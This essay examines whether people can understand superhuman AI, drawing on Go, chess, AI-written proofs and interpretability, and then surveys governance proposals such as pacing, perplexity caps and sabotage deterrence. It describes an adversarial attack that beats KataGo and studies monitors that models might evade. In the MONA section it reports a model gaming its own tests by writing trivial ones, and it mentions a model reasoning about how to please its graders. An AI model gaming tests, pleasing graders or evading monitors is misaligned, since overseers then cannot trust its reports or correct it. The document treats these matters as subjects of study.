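In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo two games to one. He started each game with two extra stones, an advantage of about 18 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, adds that he had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

To win the second game, he chose a standard opening sequence so long and complicated that it fills most of a corner. He had memorised the answers by studying with KataGo. The sequence left less of the board for KataGo to catch up in.

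In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo. Morse thought that Shin had calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, and that his weakness was judgement. Shin might see one line that left him seven points ahead and a different line that left him nine ahead, but be unable to tell which was which. Wu similarly observes that professionals sometimes out-calculate the best programs in sharp fights, but that nobody outplays the programs by judging long-term advantages better.

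After ten years of study, the best human player has learned many of the programs' ideas but still can't judge a whole position as well as they can. To assess a superintelligence's strategic advice, people would need that kind of judgement most, because such advice usually depends on weighing many different kinds of considerations.

### Odd strategies that beat the programs

The Chinese newspaper also says that human players mostly try to avoid fighting the AI. When it starts a fight or leaves one of its own groups undefended, they assume that it has already worked out a reply, though sometimes it has no good one.

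Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an AI only to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This AI won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses easily to human amateurs. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo does not detect the threat in time. KataGo still lost 72% of the games when it examined ten million positions per move.

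Human experts have learned this strategy and can consistently beat several superhuman programs with it, without a computer's help. People can therefore understand some of a system's worst decisions even though they cannot match its best ones. However, Wang and colleagues found the weakness by playing a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. People may not be able to practise this way against a system whose weaknesses they most need to know.

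A known weakness can still be hard to remove. KataGo's developer added examples of the attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new variants of them still won 65% of games against one retrained version and 56% against a later one that had much more time to search.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero taught itself chess without seeing a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many familiar human concepts in its network. This suggests that some chess concepts come from the game more than from the people who play it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people do not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

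When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network produces thousands of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, v, one for each activation, with as many weights as possible equal to zero. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for weights that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ stands for the activations in the chosen line and z⁻ for those in a rejected one. The dot means that we multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The total measures how strongly a position shows the concept, so AlphaZero's plan shows at least as much of it as the rejected plan does. To find things that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the inequality.

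Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 1.7%.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

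| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the average gain statistically significant but describe the study as only a proof of concept. They are right to be cautious, because if teaching had no effect and each of the ten results that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would still rise about one time in eighteen.

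After studying 12 or 16 strange solutions, the grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues controlled for such general learning when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters. They think players this experienced look for unusual moves anyway, which is plausible but untested.

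Some of AlphaZero's individual plans are easy to explain once somebody has found them, including why they work and when they would fail. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero used the bishop to provoke a black pawn into advancing before retreating it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would be losing.

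The concept that connects this puzzle with the others is harder to grasp. Schut and colleagues describe it roughly as improving one's pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common for AlphaZero. Their description would also fit much of ordinary chess. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and may have learned something that nobody has managed to put into words.

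### Proofs by AI

A proof states why a theorem is true, so an AI that proves a theorem explains its result in a way AlphaZero never did. People still have to be able to follow the proof, and in the first major case of 2026 they could do so almost at once. As Park recounts, on May 20 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and explained it in human terms.

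They could do this partly because the model had used tools from number theory that people had developed for other purposes. Checking the argument by computer was harder. One team completed a version in Lean only by assuming two deep results from number theory without proof. So experts understood the argument before a computer had checked all of it.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take a person 16 years. Five days after the release, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than 1/200 as long. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that computer checks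 confirmed it as well. Reading this version at the same speed would take less than a month. An AI's first explanation may thus be far longer than it needs to be.

It is less clear who understands the proof. Alpöge guided the approach and so presumably knows the overall strategy. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Lean's certificate doesn't show whether anyone understands the proof.

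Specialists quickly understood two other results from the same month. One was a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), a startup's AI system found the proof on the third day of a run. That month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The proof-checking program Lean has also verified it.

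The other result is a fast method for finding a minimum spanning tree, which connects every point in a network using the links with the lowest total length or cost. The method needs no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted it on November 23. In another post, Aaronson quotes them as writing that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas. They verified, simplified and clarified those ideas, so at least three people understood the method before it was made public.

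These examples suggest that a few experts can understand a single important AI result within days or weeks. The examples may not be typical, because mathematicians study the most famous results first. If an ordinary result took three experts three weeks each to understand, a batch of 300 would take 2,700 weeks of expert work, or more than fifty years for one person. AI systems can produce another batch long before people have finished studying the first.

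### Verified and understood findings

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, said that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want.

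Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, propose that scientists keep track of the difference. A verified finding is one that people have checked by accepted methods, such as a replication or a proof in Lean. It becomes an understood finding when members of the scientific community can also explain it, defend it and contest it. They suggest four rules:

- A paper that reports a result found by AI says whether any human can explain why it holds.
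- An argument that depends on a finding nobody understands says so.
- Funders and universities treat explaining such findings as research in its own right.
- Researchers first explain the findings whose failure would be most costly, or on which many others depend.

By these definitions, the Aaronson–Ambainis proof and the spanning-tree method are understood, while the Riemann proof is certainly verified but perhaps not yet understood. The labels are crude, because understanding comes in degrees and one specialist's understanding of a proof may not help others much. But using them would stop people from assuming that they know more about why things are true just because they have more correct answers.

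Mathematicians have faced a smaller version of this problem. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than a person could. Heidari and Mohseni point out that mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program. A proof written by AI may have no strategy that any human understands. But doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and Heidari and Mohseni would let them use a treatment discovered by AI in the same way, provided that it succeeds in clinical trials.

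### Reading a model's reasons from inside

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI produces its outputs. Someone who has to take an AI's advice partly on trust would like to know how the AI arrived at it, because the AI's stated reasons may not be what led to the advice. Interpretability researchers try to find this out by studying the AI's neural network.

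Researchers have fully understood only very small networks. Park describes one that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, which is like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. When they examined its inner workings, they found that it turned each number into an angle and added numbers by rotating around a circle, rather than memorising the answers. They could recognise this method only because they already knew the relevant mathematics.

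Large language models are far harder to understand. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to get, and that it would concentrate on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

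Such a translation could be very useful even if it doesn't explain a decision. Suppose a model recommends a supplier, and the text shows that it was thinking about how to please whoever would grade the answer. That is a good reason to check the recommendation, but people still wouldn't know whether the supplier is a good choice. Translation may also fail where people have no suitable words. Schut and colleagues had exact mathematical descriptions of the concepts from AlphaZero, but most of the content was lost when they tried to put the concepts into English.

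### From games and proofs to strategy

The record so far gives some support to Deutsch's optimism. Experts who have closely studied a single superhuman decision have usually understood a good deal of it, and in none of these cases did specialists spend years on an idea without understanding any of it. But the cases are skewed in favour of optimism, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability, and the mathematical problems came from people.

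The conditions were also unusually good for learning. A Go player can check any move with KataGo within seconds, as often as they like. A central bank that sets interest rates eight times a year would need almost 19 years to make as many decisions as Shin Jin-seo made in his second game against KataGo, and each time it would see only the result of the option it chose. The rules of Go also stay the same, so what a player learned in 2017 is still true. But if a government learns how a rival state responds to threats, the rival may change its behaviour, especially once it has its own AI adviser.

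Go professionals, working full time, needed up to two years to learn what they could from the programs. A general who receives an AI's plan during a war may have only an afternoon to understand it. Present language models have one advantage over KataGo as teachers, because they can answer the general's questions in plain language. But the answers may be persuasive without being the real reasons for the plan, and an afternoon is too short to check them by trying the idea in other cases.

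The lack of a proof checker for plans may matter most. A mathematician who gets stuck on a step of a certified proof knows that the step is right, so it makes sense to keep studying it. A general who can't see the point of an AI's plan doesn't know whether the plan is sound. A plan that looks like a mistake may be a good one, as AlphaGo's move 37 was, or it may really be a mistake, as when KataGo let its opponent capture a ring of its stones.

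## What humans can do before a superintelligence exists

Before a superintelligence exists, people can decide whether anyone builds it, how quickly, and how capable it may become, without having to foresee any of its actions. In a conflict with such a system, they could prepare only for actions they could imagine, and might not recognise the winning one when they saw it. People who expect a superintelligence's decisions to be incomprehensible think humanity is in a similar position to Shin Jin-seo when he played the Go program KataGo. He won with two extra stones and far more thinking time, which people had agreed before the first move. Once play began, he had to respond to whatever the program did.

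Early choices could matter even if a superintelligence had exactly the right goals. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes OpenAI's leaders as warning that an AI with such goals might still escape human control if it were far above human comprehension. But people who act early have to set limits for a system nobody has seen.

### Not building it

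In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so no one should build it. In October 2025, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

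*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a ban might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence, while people kept access to current, safe applications. The parties would not trust one another, so verification is central to the plan. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are and what their owners use them for, which requires very little understanding of how a superintelligence thinks.

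An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. But a fixed cap on computing power becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after five years a training run at the cap would achieve what took 243 times as much computing power when the cap was set. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research on algorithms too, as Scher and colleagues propose. That research is harder to detect than a data centre, because some of it needs only a few people and a modest number of chips.

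Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He argues that authoritarian states might build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

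Lifland thinks the United States should pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing. This plan is less risky than a permanent halt by one country, but it still uses up some of the American lead. A twelve-month lead, for example, would shrink to four months if China kept working through eight months of failed talks.

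### Slowing down

A pause is the extreme form of what people in the AI industry call pacing. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signers wanted society to have the option of gaining time, and said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

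That autumn, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. His second essay set out five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz discusses one by one in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Three would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with an employee's access. The other two concern speed, and one of these would limit how quickly AI can improve AI.

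Under that limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to develop the next one. Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait. The company has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei as saying the main reasons are to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights.

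If each model designs its successor, their decisions build on one another, and people who haven't understood the second model have little hope of understanding the third. A wait between generations lets evaluators study each model before it shapes the next. They would need tests that reveal dangerous behaviour within the time allowed, which may become harder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that AI is getting more difficult to understand and control, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). If he is right, evaluators would learn less about each new generation from a wait of the same length.

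Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the proposal is hopelessly small. He compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and writes that Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. He supposes that only six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Even that overstates the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

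Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step, and it is reasonable on those terms. It delays a company by at most two weeks relative to its rivals and shows whether evaluators can do anything useful with the time. Lifland's objection is harder to answer. He thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so American law alone could not provide enough time. As Lifland reads him, Amodei seems to think it could. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to align a superintelligence, which can't be determined from the timing of model releases.

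### Capping how far AI may exceed people

On November 30, 2026, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting the capability of AI itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* explains that the company wants both to build AI and to cap it so that people stay in control. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, an inspector, or a penalty.

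It does suggest a yardstick, called perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that did come next. Then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its average loss is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens each time would get the same scores. Lower scores are better.

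OpenAI publishes the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Small differences per token accumulate over a text. If the logarithms are natural, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 makes a 1,000-token passage about 2.5 × 10³⁰ (e⁷⁰) times more probable.

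Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what AI can do comes from training a model to compress a huge body of text, which is equivalent to predicting it. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is also useful for testing a model whose reasoning people can't follow. The text already contains the next token, so the test depends little on human judgement, which limits most other tests of a superhuman system.

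But the score doesn't show what a model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki admits he doesn't know what will appear near 0.70. The scale also has no mark for human ability, so it can't directly measure how far AI exceeds people. Pachocki would instead tie the first limit to monitoring, with companies staying below it until they reached a milestone such as a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

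Companies' losses per token are not directly comparable, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 120 on the same page, one using 130 tokens and the other 160. They predict the page equally well, but their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit based on unadjusted loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by adjusting scores to a common number of tokens, which would give the two models in this example equal scores.

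A model with a lower loss can also be wrong more often. Suppose two models take a true-or-false test. The first gives the right answer a probability of 51% on every question, so it is always right, and its loss is 0.67. The second gives the right answer 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth, so it is wrong a tenth of the time, but its loss is 0.10. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result for a common type of language model. If such a model predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong with very low perplexity.

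### What a perplexity cap would miss

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool. But loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

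His figures are in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a cap would have stopped the weaker model first. Anthropic has a commercial reason to dislike a cap that would restrict it early, but these comparisons are between OpenAI's own models. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph the same way. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite almost three years of progress between them.

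Kaplan also thinks that companies could evade a cap with almost no sacrifice by training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a crude example. A model that never uses the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z, however capable the model is otherwise. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might find it hard to tell whether a company had chosen an unusual training method to evade the cap.

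Finally, Kaplan worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues add that a cap creates an overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but not yet used. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year during a two-year cap, then when the cap ended, a company could train as though it had nine times the computing power. Others could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because an overhang does net harm only if the later burst outweighs the time gained, and because amending a flawed standard would be easier than creating one from nothing.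 They would also limit research on pretraining algorithms.

Kaplan would also track a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants at least as much attention given to AI's share of the research and the quality of monitoring. These measures are closer to what people fear, but a model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that ability, a problem that perplexity avoids.

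### Deterrence by sabotage

All these limits depend on rivals keeping to them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that voluntary pauses could survive competition between states, and propose relying on threats of sabotage instead. A state that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone, and one that kept control might gain a decisive strategic advantage, so rivals have reason to sabotage the project either way. If every state expects this, none will try to build one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

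*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how states could sabotage a rival's AI project, with attacks ranging from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. To keep a small attack from starting a war, it suggests that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see what happens inside. It cites as precedents that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that even the pacifist Bertrand Russell had proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union.

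Neither state carried out such an attack, and Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, stresses how rarely states do. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence is harder to recognise than a bomb, so governments would be tempted to tell themselves that nothing important was happening. Deterrence requires a state to believe that its rivals will notice its superintelligence project, dare to attack it and succeed. If the state gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier steps happen, it will see only a 34% chance of being stopped.

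A 34% chance of losing a very expensive project, with some risk of war, could still deter a cautious government, though it would be less of a deterrent to one that believed its rivals were about to succeed. Mowshowitz also doubts that sabotage would cause more than a few months' delay, since companies keep backups, and human saboteurs will have fewer opportunities as AI takes over the work. He still thinks governments should have the option ready. Sabotage may be more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one, because states could use inspections to judge when a threat was justified.

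Deterrence requires less human understanding than most plans because nobody has to know how a superintelligence would reason. But intelligence agencies would have to distinguish a project close to producing one from an ordinary large training run, and even the developers may not know how close they are.

### Building only narrow systems

One proposal is to keep building narrow AI systems and forgo any AI that combines superhuman ability with generality and the freedom to act on its own. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can without raising fears that it will take over a government. Chemists might not understand why a narrow system recommends a drug, but they would know what kind of output to expect and could test the drug in trials. Regulators would have to understand which combinations of abilities are dangerous, which is much easier to learn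 than the reasons behind every recommendation.

Narrow systems can still do harm. A system that finds medicines can also search for poisons, and one that is superhuman only at hacking could cripple a hospital if someone told it to. People can also connect several narrow systems to a program that chooses among them, and the result may be general even though none of its parts is.

Commercial pressure is a bigger obstacle. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was general-purpose, and a company that sells one model for mathematics, programming and medical questions has a large advantage over one that must develop three. A land tax also isn't a narrow problem, since good advice on it draws on economics, law and politics. Allowing only narrow systems would therefore give up much of what people hope to get from a superintelligence, and it would probably need the same inspections as a ban.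 But it would make a ban easier to accept, because people could still have new drugs and materials while the ban lasted.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a normal technology, oppose most of these restrictions. They argue that limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers concentrates power and creates single points of failure, and that the restrictions will fail to contain it as training gets cheaper. They prefer resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information needed to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would rely on email filters and banks' payment checks to stop fraud.

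OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that AI about as capable as the systems of the time should face few new rules, and treats superintelligence as a separate case. Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push* reports that the company also wants a system of safeguards across society, modelled on cybersecurity and building codes.

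Resilience can work without anyone understanding the attacker. The automatic trading pause that ended the Flash Crash didn't depend on knowing why prices were falling. A hospital with paper records and its own generator can likewise survive a kind of cyberattack nobody has thought of, because it can keep working without its computers or outside power, whatever caused the outage.

Resilience works less well against an opponent that studies the defences and changes its plans, and it fails if the first defeat is permanent, as the extinction that MIRI expects would be. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that policies designed for such an event make more likely dangers worse. For instance, if a few companies controlled all advanced AI, hospitals and banks might not get the tools to defend themselves. But society can have both resilience and restrictions, which conflict only where a restriction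 keeps useful AI from defenders.

### The costs of delay

Slowing AI also postpones its benefits. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

A rough calculation can help decide whether to delay superintelligence. Suppose that it would save ten million lives a year, so a year's delay would lose ten million lives. If it might also kill all eight billion people alive, the delay is expected to save more lives than it loses when it lowers that risk by more than 10 million / 8 billion, or one in 800. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it should accept the delay, because the risk would fall by one in 100. If the risk is only one in 10,000, the delay would lose more lives than it saved even if it removed the risk completely.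 Counting future generations would favour caution much more strongly.

The calculation assumes that people use the year well and that nobody else goes ahead in the meantime. If a careless developer takes the lead, the delay may raise the risk. A government that controls who may use advanced chips to enforce a delay might also keep that power for other purposes.

### If superintelligence is not near

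Resilience, outside testing and better security for model weights are worth paying for whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. Resilience, for example, also helps protect hospitals from ordinary criminals. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for developing ways to slow AI, which is also reasonable because it takes little effort, even if they may never be needed. Narrow systems are useful in any case, but refusing to build general ones would mean giving up large benefits if those systems would never have become dangerous.

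A cap does almost no harm if AI stops improving before reaching it. It is harder to justify if AI keeps getting more useful without coming close to superintelligence. Perplexity can't be used to tell that case from the dangerous one, so the cap would block good products for little gain. A ban has the same problem, because inspecting chips and outlawing research would be a burden even if no one could build the machine it forbids.

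A long halt and deterrence by sabotage are the hardest options to justify unless superintelligence is near. If it is fifty years away, a country that bombs a data centre has risked a war to stop a project that would have failed anyway. But governments can't wait until the danger is obvious to start negotiating, because treaties take years and the last steps to superintelligence might take months. Someone who accepts Erdil's estimate of a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 has good reason to support starting inspections and talks now, and to oppose military strikes.

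## What humans can do once its decisions exceed their understanding

Even if people built a superintelligence that faithfully did what they asked, they would still have to know what to ask for. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that this would be hard, because many of the system's options would fit human concepts badly or not at all.

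Conitzer can't give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve them. He assumes the humans obey and asks whether the ants would be well served by their own standards. In seven short fictional memoirs, humans serve the ants under different rules, and none of the rules works completely well.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They never study disease, and when the ants start dying in large numbers, they carry on with their usual tasks. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like, and killing anteaters gives them great satisfaction. They cover the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies in order to spear them.

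Writers on AI often warn that a system may pursue its goal disastrously, for example by turning everything into paperclips. People can foresee that danger, but the ants could not have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. Conitzer's other five memoirs describe ways to prevent such disasters, and most of these methods resemble real proposals.

### Only actions that people recognise

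In the third memoir, the humans can study the world in their spare time, but they still do only their old jobs for the ants. They identify a fungus that is destroying the colonies but do nothing about it. Conitzer thinks an AI might behave like this if its developers trained it to copy demonstrations, or forbade it to act on theories that people can't understand.

The rule in the fifth memoir is looser. The humans may act on what they have learned, as long as the ants can recognise each action. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

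Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method from Google DeepMind that has a similar effect. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ and r₃ are later rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The system can therefore learn a long plan that scores well for reasons nobody understands. MONA ignores the later rewards and instead adds a, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in the long run:

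r₁ + a.

The system can still learn long plans, but it has an incentive to learn only those whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote a program to pass them. Suppose that either kind of test earns one point, and that the program then has a 60% chance of earning a second point if the tests are thorough and is certain to earn it if they are trivial. Without discounting, ordinary training favours trivial tests by 2 points to 1.6. Under MONA, the second point doesn't affect the choice of tests, so an overseer who prefers thorough tests can make them the higher-scoring choice. In the real experiment, ordinary training led to trivial tests, high scores and poor programs. The model trained with MONA scored lower but wrote much better programs.

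MONA can't stop a system from fooling the overseer with a single action. It also keeps the system from learning "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good", a drawback that Conitzer's fifth memoir illustrates. Farquhar and colleagues accepted this drawback for strongly superhuman systems, but did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes could do only limited damage. Overseers could reduce the drawback by studying unfamiliar actions before judging them, and MONA allows them to carry out an entire research project to do so.

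A more serious problem is that people may recognise an action without recognising its effects. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from MIRI, describes a program that searched for a circuit to produce a regular signal. It found one that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. An inspector could have recognised every component without knowing what the circuit was doing.

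### An AI that only answers questions

In the fourth memoir, the humans are allowed to tell the ants things but not to intervene. They can communicate where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease, and the fungus spreads. Conitzer compares this to Scientist AI, a design by the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" as an alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. It would form theories to explain its data and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It could assist scientists and help researchers build more intelligent systems safely. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would do harm, and blocking the action if the risk was too high.

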